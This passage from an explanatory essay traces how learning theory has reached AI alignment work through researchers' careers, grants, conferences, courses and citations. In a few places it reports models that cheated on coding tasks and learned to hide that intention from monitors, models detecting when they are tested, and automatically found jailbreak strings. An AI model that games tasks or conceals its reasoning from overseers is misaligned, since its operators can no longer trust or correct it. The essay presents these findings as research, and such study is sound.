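TRAK, introduced in 2023 by Sung Min Park, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT, makes the connection to kernels explicit. It replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around the final weights, which represents each example by its gradient. It then compresses the gradients by projecting them onto random directions, which roughly preserves their inner products. This turns the problem into an ordinary regression, and statisticians already have a formula for how removing an example affects a regression. TRAK averages over several trained networks to reduce noise.

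TRAK, like Lin's work on finding features, takes its kernel from the trained network. The infinite-width theorem doesn't cover that kernel, so the evidence for TRAK has to come from retraining. Park and colleagues trained many models on random parts of a dataset and checked whether TRAK predicted how their outputs would differ. With a handful of trained models, TRAK matched methods that need thousands. The theory was useful because it suggested an approximation that turned an intractable problem into a familiar one.

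Logan Engstrom and Andrew Ilyas, another of TRAK's creators, introduced a different method, MAGIC, in 2025. They observed that existing estimates for large networks often correlate only weakly with the true effects of changing the training data. MAGIC differentiates through the entire training run, step by step, rather than approximating the network or its Hessian, and its predictions come close to the results of retraining. The method relies on calculus and careful engineering more than on any theory of generalization. Computing the effect on each new output takes another pass through the run, which requires a lot of computation.

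Singular learning theory led to another alternative that year. Researchers connected with Timaeus avoid inverting H by sampling many sets of weights near the trained solution and measuring how the losses on z and q vary together. The estimated effect of giving z more weight is

−n × Cov(L(z), L(q))

The sampling-based estimate agrees with the classical formula to first order if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and it is also well defined when some directions are flat. The patterning experiment on a reward model used this kind of sampling and applied attribution to change the model, whereas Anthropic's 2023 study used attribution to explain one.

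## Theorists who moved into alignment work

Roger Grosse and Aleksander Madry, who both helped develop data attribution, took safety jobs at AI companies while university professors. Other theorists have made similar moves. Such a move can bring a theorem or method into alignment research, or only a person who is good at mathematics. The best way to tell which is to look at what each person worked on afterwards.

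| Person | Earlier field | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Quantum computing | OpenAI (2017), Alignment Research Center (2021), US government (2024), OpenAI Foundation board (2026) |
| Scott Aaronson | Computational complexity, quantum computing | OpenAI (2022), on leave from the University of Texas |
| Aleksander Madry | Algorithms, optimization, robustness | OpenAI (2023), on leave from MIT |
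| Roger Grosse | Optimization of neural networks | Anthropic (by 2023), alongside the University of Toronto |
| Boaz Barak | Complexity, cryptography, deep learning theory | OpenAI (2024), alongside Harvard |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning, including generalization theory | OpenAI board (2024), alongside Carnegie Mellon |
| Jascha Sohl-Dickstein | Physics, deep learning theory | Anthropic (2024), from Google |
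| Jacob Tsimerman | Number theory, geometry | OpenAI (2026), on leave from the University of Toronto |

### Debate and interactive proofs

Christiano was one of Aaronson's students at MIT, where the two wrote a paper on quantum money. Aaronson recalls in *OpenAI!*, a blog post from June 2022, that Christiano then began a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley while working part-time on AI safety. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, he led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, which does not draw on quantum computing, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

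Computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory problems require, shaped another of Christiano's projects. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable person judges them. Suppose one debater claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total, but the judge has time to look up only one of the numbers. The opponent disputes the total and asks for the totals of the two halves. The judge checks that these add up to the claimed total. If they do, and the claimed total is wrong, at least one of the halves must have a wrong total too. The opponent picks that half and asks again. After 20 rounds of halving, one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

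The idea of debate comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same judge reading a single written argument could settle only the questions in NP, which most theorists believe is a smaller class.

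This counts as using mainstream theory because the case for debate depends on it. But the theory is about how to check answers, not which solution training selects. It also assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes. Nobody can guarantee either when the players are two trained networks and the judge is a person.

Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In one ARC project, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) estimated how likely a language model is to produce an output too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. ARC has hired some researchers with doctorates in theoretical computer science, such as Eric Neyman and Victor Lecomte, but they didn't come from the field that studies double descent or the neural tangent kernel.

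Christiano later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He is still a government adviser but will recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### Aaronson's watermark

Aaronson went to OpenAI to find out what complexity theory could contribute to alignment, and wrote that he did not know the answer. One project he considered, the closest to learning theory, was about learning in dangerous environments, where one wrong query might kill the learner. Classical learning theory assumes that the learner survives its mistakes. A commenter on his post pointed out that danger also makes the computation harder. If no mistake is permanent, an efficient algorithm can do nearly as well as possible in the long run, but if some are, the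 same task is NP-hard and probably has no efficient algorithm.

His best-known work at OpenAI was more practical. He designed a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that identifies text as the output of a language model. Such a model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability p and normally draws one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The model then picks the candidate with the largest value of

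r^(1/p)

Suppose two words are possible, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If their values of r are 0.6 and 0.5, they score 0.51 and 0.06, so the model writes the more likely word. If the values are 0.3 and 0.9, they score 0.20 and 0.66, so it writes the less likely one. The values of r look random to anyone without the key, and each word still has its original probability of appearing, so the watermark shouldn't make the text worse.

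Anyone with the key can recompute r for each token in a text and add up the values of

ln(1/(1 − r))

The score averages 1 per token in ordinary text and is higher in watermarked text, because the scheme favours tokens with a high r. If every token were a choice between two equally likely options, the watermarked average would be 1.5. A 200-token passage would then score about 300, compared with about 200 for ordinary text, whose scores at that length have a standard deviation of only about 14. But a token to which the model assigns a probability of 1 carries no signal, because the scheme has no alternatives to choose from.

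Aaronson's watermarking scheme relies on pseudorandom functions, a tool from cryptography. It addresses misuse such as cheating and spam, not the goals a model acquires. Paraphrasing the text can remove the watermark. OpenAI built a prototype but had not released it by August 2024. Aaronson clearly brought his skills as a theorist to this work, but no results about how networks generalize.

### Researchers from deep learning theory

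Barak is the clearest example of a learning theorist in a safety role. On his website, he describes himself as a theoretical computer scientist who has focused in recent years on the foundations of machine learning and on AI safety. He co-authored the paper on the double descent experiments led by Preetum Nakkiran, who was his doctoral student.

At OpenAI, Barak co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced deliberative alignment. In this method, a model first answers risky requests with OpenAI's written safety rules in its prompt. Developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on those answers, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules and reason about them. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using scores from a second model that can see the rules.

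In 2025 Manas Joglekar, Barak and colleagues trained a model to add a confession after its answers, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty, so admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce the model's reward. They argue that this works as long as telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Like the arguments about scheming, this is a claim about which of several solutions training selects. They support the claim with experiments, and the method does not rely on double descent or any theorem about simplicity.

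Kolter, who co-wrote the proof that uniform convergence bounds can fail, chairs the Safety and Security Committee that Christiano joined. It oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. Such committees do not publish papers that could show his theorem's influence. His university research is closer to safety practice. In 2023 Andy Zou, Kolter and colleagues showed that an automated search could find odd strings of text that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. Strings found using open models often worked on closed ones too.

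Madry is harder to classify. At MIT he worked on algorithms and optimization, and later on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a network. His group's defence trains a network on each input with the worst small change applied, instead of on the original input. In 2023 OpenAI made him head of Preparedness, the team that assesses whether new models could enable catastrophes such as biological attacks. In July 2024 it moved him to a job focused on reasoning.

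Madry nevertheless co-wrote a safety study in 2025 with Bowen Baker and others. They found that a model's written reasoning often revealed that it was cheating on coding tasks, and that heavy training against such reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. His departure was announced in May 2026. A list of safety hires would have included him in 2023 but might have dropped him a year later, although he was still doing some safety research.

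Grosse helped invent the Hessian approximation that made Anthropic's study of influence functions feasible. This is the best example in this section of a theorist bringing his own mainstream result into alignment work. The method comes from optimization theory, however, and does not explain why networks generalize.

Sohl-Dickstein is a less clear example, because a research job at Anthropic is not necessarily a safety job. At Google he helped develop the theory of infinitely wide networks. In 2026 Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published a study of misalignment that splits a model's errors into bias and variance, terms that also appear in the theory of double descent. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 2 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half has the same average squared error,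 all of it from variance.

A model that consistently pursues a wrong goal should mostly show bias. The researchers found that the longer models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. They suggest that failures of capable AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The method uses a standard statistical concept, but the variance here comes largely from repeated attempts by the same model, whereas in the regression example it came from noise in the training labels.

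Most of the learning theory that alignment researchers have used was developed by people who did not move into the field themselves. Watanabe developed singular learning theory, but Murfet and Hoogland brought it into alignment. Wentworth and the participants in the NTK distillation worked from published papers. Joar Skalse is a partial exception, since he co-wrote both the comparison of SGD with random sampling and the paper that defined deceptive alignment. Following researchers' careers is therefore a poor way to trace how results move between the two fields.

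### The hiring wave of 2026

Tsimerman announced on July 23, 2026, that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He said the next day that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety "as much as I can", according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He is a pure mathematician rather than a learning theorist, and is best known for proving, with Jonathan Pila and Ananth Shankar, the André–Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic and geometry.

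Jacob Tsimerman co-wrote a 2025 paper on ways AI could lead to the deaths of most or all of humanity, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize, to join OpenAI* (2026). He thinks mathematicians can help to understand how systems of AI agents behave and can prove that these systems won't act in unintended ways, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) similarly describes a plan to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI.

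A proof of this kind needs an exact definition of unintended behaviour. The participants in the NTK distillation had the same problem in 2022, when they could not turn a question about deception into a statement about sine waves. A very able mathematician may get further, but the definition is as much an obstacle as the proof. Tsimerman's plan also draws on different theory from the one that explains generalization.

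Jelani Nelson, a Berkeley computer scientist who designs algorithms for summarizing data too large to store, joined Anthropic. He too is a theorist from outside learning theory, and joining Anthropic does not necessarily mean he does safety research.

张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* cites a list of 2026 moves from universities to AI companies, compiled by the news site The Information. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic.

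Two of these four have worked on learning theory. Koyejo co-wrote *Double Descent Demystified*, and Barkeshli, a physicist, has studied how learning rate, depth and width affect the early stages of training. Koyejo went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's most capable models. Barkeshli's employer is known for safety research, but it also builds such models. Without knowing what each job involves, we can't treat either move as evidence that learning theory is entering alignment work.

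AI companies have also hired academics from fields well outside mathematics and computer science. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites a rough count by The Atlantic that found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. The article also mentions biologists, philosophers, and physicists who study black holes and string theory. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors within a few months to study the effect of AI on jobs.

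### Theorists who went to work on capabilities

Theorists also move into work that makes AI more capable. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians have left universities for OpenAI, Google, and startups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. The number theorist Ken Ono, for example, moved from the University of Virginia to Axiom, which Physics Today describes as developing AI tools to verify mathematical proofs.

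Similar tools could check code written by AI, so this work could make AI systems safer as well as more capable. Tsimerman hopes to use verification for safety, while Axiom's investors value the company at $1.6 billion. The mathematics might be much the same in both cases, even though the purposes differ.

The Chinese outlet 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) reports that three days before Tsimerman announced his move into AI safety, a former student of his had used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for 87 years. The student was already working on AI mathematics at Anthropic.

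Greg Yang, a learning theorist who developed Tensor Programs and co-invented μP, helped found the AI company xAI in 2023. No theorist in a safety role has brought to alignment a result about deep learning that is as useful there as μP is for training large models.

Sébastien Bubeck, who publicly welcomed Tsimerman to OpenAI, is another example. In 2021 he and Mark Sellke proved that, under certain assumptions, a network needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than just to fit it. For n examples with d numbers each, fitting takes roughly n parameters, while fitting smoothly takes roughly n × d. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 numbers each, the two figures are about 50,000 and 150 million. The theorem is relevant to safety because it is harder to cause errors in a smooth function by making small changes to its input. But Bubeck went on to develop small language models at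 Microsoft and then to work on AI for mathematics and science at OpenAI.

### Why they moved

Aaronson had stayed out of alignment research for years. Before the offer came, he wrote on his blog that he would need a technical question about alignment that he might be able to answer. He told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, and that alignment had long had neither. He changed his mind because researchers could now test ideas on language models. He also told Filan that mathematical theory explains almost none of deep learning's success.

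He moved into alignment because experiments had become possible, which gives little support to the idea that learning theory had become useful for alignment. He also credited Christiano and others with laying the foundations of a mathematical theory of alignment, but he called the theory primitive, and it drew mainly on complexity theory.

Tsimerman gave a different reason. He considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks a machine learning company is the best place for him to work on it. His move also partly reflects his expectation that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students. Some colleagues resented his decision, which one professor called "a dick move" in off-the-record comments to Coda Story.

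Researchers repeatedly mention access to resources. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed its data, computing power and budget to research the safety of frontier models. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, said it would be hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students. He expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there.

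Pay probably matters more than these accounts suggest. Over roughly two decades, annual income for the top 1% of AI researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Aaronson wrote that money was not his main consideration, and Ono said that his salary at Axiom is similar to his old one, though he also has shares in the company. People rarely say in public that money is their main reason, so such statements are weak evidence about the group as a whole. Anthropic seems to take the question of motive seriously. Axios (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, and that its interviews include a question about putting the mission ahead of the share price.

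### Why famous names cannot measure the flow

Reporters notice prizewinners and surprising moves. Suppose 300 theorists join AI companies in a year, 30 of them to work on safety. If reporters write about one in three of the safety moves and one in thirty of the others, they will cover 10 safety moves and 9 others. A reader would conclude that about half the theorists went into safety, when only a tenth did.

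Famous researchers are also unrepresentative of those who move to industry. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026) opens with well-known cases such as Geoffrey Hinton's move to Google, but it follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to US census data on employment, as Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) explains. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones, and about 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later. Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cites another study in which moves rose especially sharply among young, highly cited researchers. If learning theory is reaching alignment teams through people, most of them are probably recent students who receive no news coverage.

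Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups. The figures don't separate learning theorists from specialists in vision or robotics, or safety jobs from other jobs, so they don't show how many theorists moved into alignment work. Even a complete count of departures might leave out Barak and Grosse, who kept their university posts.

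The output of people who have moved is also harder to see. The study of 42,000 researchers found that those who go to industry publish less and patent more, and Aaronson told his readers not to expect proprietary information from his time at OpenAI. A company might be using a theorem internally without any outsider knowing. A better study would start with everyone who published on learning theory in a given year, record each person's job five years later, and classify those jobs by the work involved instead of by employer. It would then check whether any theorem from the papers each person wrote before moving supports a step in the papers they wrote afterward.

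## Shared funding, venues and teaching

Most learning theorists will never work at an AI company, but grants, conferences and courses can still put them in contact with alignment researchers. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began funding such contact on a large scale.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is an international research fund that AISI launched with over £15 million. The year before, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, *TAIS RFP*, included the theoretical study of inductive biases among its 21 research areas.

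UK AISI arranged its research questions by academic discipline so that people from outside alignment could go straight to their own field. The areas include learning theory and computational complexity theory, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. In its forum announcement, AISI said it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates.

The advisory board also mixes the fields, with members including Zico Kolter, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, and Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the behavioral selection model. In their statements for UK AISI, Goldwasser and Lincoln both praise the search for provable guarantees of alignment, which is closer to the complexity theory behind debate than to the study of why networks generalize.

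The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants refine their plans, and in February 2026 announced grants for 60, about one in 13 of the original applications. By then, new partners had increased the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the whole sum went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

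### What the learning-theory agenda asks

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* groups its problems under eight headings, from training dynamics to agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an ideal agent should believe and do). The part on inductive bias starts from the same ambiguity as CoinRun. AISI asks which optimizers and architectures most strongly favour helpful or deceptive behaviour, and what is the simplest toy setting in which a known failure on unfamiliar inputs is the most probable result of training. A theorem that identified such a setting would clearly build on learning theory.

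Other problems concern irreversible mistakes. Theorists often measure a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step shrinks to zero. AISI asks for an algorithm whose regret grows this slowly in environments with traps, and proposes password guessing as the test.

Suppose a box gives 1 unit of reward a day once it is open, has 1,000 possible passwords, and allows one guess a day. If wrong guesses are harmless, a learner needs about 500 days on average to find the password, after which its regret stops growing. If one wrong guess locks the box forever, the learner has a 1/1,000 chance of opening it, and its expected regret grows by 0.999 units a day indefinitely. No learning algorithm can do better, so a useful theorem has to specify what extra information would make such an environment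 safe to learn. Scott Aaronson considered a similar problem when he joined OpenAI.

Some of AISI's questions are about goals that a model cannot observe. People care about things like suffering, but a model sees only text, images and occasional human judgements. If a patient's chart looks the same whether the patient has recovered or is hiding pain, more charts will not reveal which outcome the model produced. AISI asks when the available data determine the true reward and, when they do not, whether one can still calculate upper and lower limits on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

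The agenda also addresses a weakness in the theory of debate and similar methods. Some proofs guarantee honest behaviour in all but a small fraction ε of cases. With ε = 0.001 and a million decisions, the guarantee leaves out about 1,000 decisions, and in a dangerous setting one of these may be enough to cause a disaster. The proofs also assume that training comes close enough to an equilibrium of the game, and AISI asks whether learning theory can be used to detect when a model is stuck elsewhere.

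The reading list includes Nick Littlestone's 1988 work on learning from mistakes alongside Carlsmith's report on scheming and Vanessa Kosoy's forum posts on a learning theory of agents. UK AISI published the agenda on both its own site and the Alignment Forum, so readers of either could find it.

AISI separates problems that already have a literature from those where it knows of no earlier work. Several of the problems closest to alignment are in the second group, such as finding a limit on how fast further fine-tuning can erase safety training, or a measurable statistic that would indicate a concealed goal. The agenda is therefore good evidence that a major funder expects learning theory to be useful, but also that much of the useful theory did not yet exist in 2025.

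### The theory among the grants

In its announcement, AISI lists learning theory among the fields that the 60 projects cover, but does not give the number of projects in each field. The clearest example it describes is Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford on Energy Conserving Descent, an optimizer that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca.

Ordinary gradient descent behaves like a ball that rolls downhill with a lot of friction and stops in whichever valley it reaches. Energy Conserving Descent removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving. Over a long run, the share of time it spends in each region should follow a known probability distribution. Researchers could then, in principle, calculate how likely training is to end at one kind of solution rather than another. Researchers on this project change the algorithm to suit the theory, while singular learning theorists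 have to hope that SGD resembles the Bayesian learning they can analyse.

Silverstein and Ganguli will test the optimizer at a larger scale and examine whether it can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". That aim relies on the unmeasured assumption that the aligned solution is the more complex one, as does the safety argument from singular learning theory.

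Two other Stanford projects are close to learning theory, judging by the descriptions in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy, who works on the theory of reinforcement learning, will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system. The statistician John Duchi leads a study of the data that agents need in order to reflect honest human preferences.

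Much of the money went to other kinds of work. Economists at Yale and MIT will apply the theory of incentives to AI systems, and Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system meant to have little agency. Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) will study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A theorist who wins one of these grants has agreed to work on an alignment problem, which most theorists have not done, but the grant does not show that any existing theorem will help solve it.

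### After the first round

The UK government promised a second round for summer 2026 in its February announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but did not keep to this plan. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the programme was closed to applications and a similar one was unlikely in 2026, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

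By then, part of the AISI team that ran the fund had left to help start Resolution, a new nonprofit. Resolution says it hopes to cover learning theory, among other areas, and that its $160 million grant includes a small budget for funding work elsewhere. At the launch, its founders wrote that several nonprofits pursue alignment theory but that none had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of frontier models. They had a reason to stress this gap, since Resolution was raising money to do better, but the groups they were criticizing included Timaeus, where four of the seven founders had worked.

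### Forum posts and conference papers

Forum readers may criticize an alignment argument within hours, whereas a theorem usually goes through months of anonymous conference review. Hubinger's same-day post on double descent, for example, appeared long before any conference could have reviewed a reply. However, a theorist who follows only conferences and journals may never see the objections in the forum comments.

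Since 2025 the general conferences have carried more work that belongs to both fields. ICLR 2025 accepted Wu and Sahai's theorem about benign overfitting under a weak teacher. ICML 2025 accepted two more theorems on weak supervision, by Medvedev and colleagues and by Mulgund and Pabbaraju, as well as the original paper on emergent misalignment. ICLR 2026 accepted Soligo and colleagues' comparison of narrow and general misalignment. Appearing at the same conference is weak evidence of contact between the fields, since these conferences accept thousands of papers and no one reads them all. The theorems on weak supervision are better evidence because they address a problem taken from alignment research.

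Two papers from 2026 define new learning problems for alignment. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, the standard framework in which a learner must, with high probability, have low error on new examples. The extended version, Aligned-PAC, has a family of imperfect requirements, or proxies, each with its own loss, examples and passing score. The new question is how many proxies a learner must see before it does well on the rest.

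For example, suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models and checks each against 225 proxies drawn at random from the family. A model that fails more than 5% of the family passes all 225 checks with a probability below 0.95²²⁵, or about 0.00001, so the chance that any of the 1,000 candidates is this bad and still passes is below 1%. But if every proxy in the family comes from CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, passing every check does not rule out the agent that runs past a displaced coin. The hard part of the problem is finding a family that represents the intended objective well, and the paper acknowledges that its guarantees depend on this.

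*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies when a finite amount of preference data is enough to improve on a weak reference model. It defines an "alignment dimension" for a class of possible rewards and proves that learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. The result has the same form as the classical theorem about VC dimension. The paper does not determine the smallest number of examples needed and leaves that to future work. Both papers build on the older, statistical branch of learning theory, and neither addresses which solution a neural network's training selects.

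### Conferences, workshops and a journal

Mathematically minded alignment researchers also have their own meetings. The largest is ILIAD, first held in 2024, which brings together more than 100 people and lets participants propose and lead sessions. The topics of its 2025 meeting included singular learning theory, and that meeting also had published proceedings. The third meeting took place in Berkeley in August 2026. Its best-documented session was a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving about scalable oversight and how hard it will be to align superhuman systems, which *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records in full. Iliad's announcement of a smaller conference, held at Carnegie Mellon in March 2026 for about 35 people, listed learning theory second among the topics, after decision theory.

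Other organizers hold events where machine learning researchers already gather. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* was held on 1–2 December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS. On the theorists' side, the 2026 paper by Simon, Kunin and colleagues grew out of a retreat funded by the AI company Imbue. The paper appealed to alignment researchers, and at least one alignment researcher helped to shape it. In their acknowledgements, Simon and colleagues thank Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus for feedback, alongside theorists such as Peter Bartlett and Andrew Gordon Wilson.

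In February 2026 Andrew Saxe, known for his mathematical analysis of how simple networks learn, advertised on LessWrong for two or three fellows to join Principia, a research agenda in London. The fellows would build models simple enough to solve exactly and use them to predict safety-relevant behaviours of large networks. The posts were initially for six months.

Saxe and Van Roy are also senior editors of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal that pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Daniel Murfet and Kosoy are on its editorial board too, and Aaronson, Christiano, Irving and Tsimerman are advisers.

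The journal's submissions show how researchers use it better than its list of editors does. Four papers under review in October 2026 dealt with panels of AI reviewers, the danger of optimizing an imperfect proxy for human values, whether capable agents must contain a model of their world, and the limits of proposed ways to control superintelligence. The proxy paper assumes an idealized form of training that guarantees a certain degree of accuracy. We would need a theory of generalization to determine when real training achieves that accuracy. These four papers are a small sample from the journal's first months, so the range of topics may change.

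### People who explain one field to the other

Before any of these institutions existed, alignment researchers often learned about theory from summaries. An important source was the Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, summarized new research and gave his opinion of it. In December 2019 he covered the papers on double descent and both of Hubinger's posts.

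Shah accepted that double descent happens in some settings but doubted that it is a general rule. He also expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit all their data, in which case behaviour past the interpolation threshold would hardly matter. He thought the case for learned optimizers did not depend on double descent. Readers of the newsletter therefore received both the theory and some of the best reasons not to rely on it. Shah later joined DeepMind and co-wrote the circuit-efficiency theory of grokking.

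Mentoring programmes for new alignment researchers have produced explanations too, such as the 2022 post on the neural tangent kernel. Hoogland was in one of these programmes when he introduced many LessWrong readers to singular learning theory in January 2023, in the post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. Liam Carroll followed with a longer series based on his master's thesis, and the 2023 summit and Timaeus came soon after. Explaining the kernel led to little further work on it, whereas the explanations of singular learning theory came at the start of a research programme. The difference may be due as much to Murfet, an expert willing to change fields, as to the posts.

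### Barak's course at Harvard

Boaz Barak taught a Harvard seminar on the foundations of deep learning for several years before he taught AI safety. A sister seminar at MIT covered implicit regularization, neural tangent kernels and generalization bounds, according to Harvard's *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning*. Barak wrote in *Call for suggestions* that his planned safety course would have roughly the same format.

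The course first ran in autumn 2025 as "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety" and had 65 students, according to Harvard's evaluation. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) specifies that students had to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, recommends that other universities copy the course.

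Barak's AI safety course took its format and prerequisites from theory, but most of its content came from elsewhere. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he describes a "tasting menu" of alignment training, jailbreaks, economics and policy. He also notes the possible conflict of interest in teaching the course while working on alignment at OpenAI.

Barak taught it again in 2026. According to his blog, the first six lectures were an introduction followed by lectures on cyber capabilities, training language models, AI that improves itself, economics, and reward hacking. None of the titles mentions generalization theory, although John Schulman's lecture on grading and reward hacking deals with a problem on AISI's learning-theory agenda. Elad Hazan at Princeton also teaches the subjects separately. His *Teaching* page lists a seminar on AI safety and alignment in 2023 and a course on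 theoretical machine learning in 2026.

The students' own research comes closer to joining the two fields. In 2025, one group studied the mechanisms of subliminal learning for its final project (Harvard, *CS 2881 AI Safety*, 2025). Another student, Valerio Pepe, published work on how emergent misalignment generalizes, which appears among the course's posts on LessWrong (*CS 2881r*, 2025). In both projects, students with the necessary mathematics worked on a puzzle about generalization that came from alignment research.

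## Citation records and researchers' own assessments

Shared courses, grants and conferences gave learning theorists and alignment researchers chances to influence one another, but citations and links are more direct evidence of whether they did. No one seems to have published a count of how often alignment papers cite learning theory, though several studies have counted something related.

### Published counts

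Early studies measured the size of the field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research activity had risen significantly since 2015. *Understanding AI alignment research*, by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), is more relevant to influence because it covers the work that alignment papers cite. They collected 707 alignment preprints and the 1,679 other preprints that these cited, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by title and abstract. Given one paper from each group, the classifier scores the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They wanted to find more alignment papers, so they did not sort the cited preprints by field.

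Somebody could still sort the citations that Kirchner and colleagues collected, but the result would miss a lot. They found that theoretical alignment research tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, but they followed citations only from preprints. Their dataset also ends in 2022, before most of the work on singular learning theory, weak supervision and emergent misalignment.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. They preferred co-authorship to citations because a citation is a noisy sign of how readers received a paper.

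The same method would work for learning theory and alignment, but only to find influence that passes through joint work. It would show Joar Skalse as a link because he co-wrote papers in both fields, but it would miss Hubinger's use of double descent, which only required him to read the paper.

Counts by topic are even less suitable. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts 69,290 papers by subject and puts learning theory in the class for work with no safety, ethics or reliability focus. That is reasonable as a description of subject matter, but a theorem stays in that class however many safety arguments depend on it. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the average AI safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. These figures measure how often other researchers cite safety work and don't cover what safety researchers cite.

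*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) is a better template for a future study. It uses a language model to grade how far papers on AI safety and AI ethics engage with the other field. One grade is for papers that name or cite the other field without discussing its positions. A similar scale could separate citation from use across thousands of alignment papers. The grading would be harder, however, because the language model would need to identify when an argument would fail without a particular theorem.

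### Links to one post on double descent

Forum links are a small enough sample to sort by hand. Between December 2019 and February 2026, 24 posts and 15 comments linked to Hubinger's *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*. Of these 39, 20 date from 2021 and 2022 and only six from 2024 or later. The table sorts them by how the linking post or comment appears to use Hubinger's post, in most cases based on the title alone.

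| Kind of link | Number |
|---|---|
| Site business, such as votes, tags and a book launch | 5 |
| Cited in a newsletter or an overview of the field | 4 |
| At least cited in another post | 17 |
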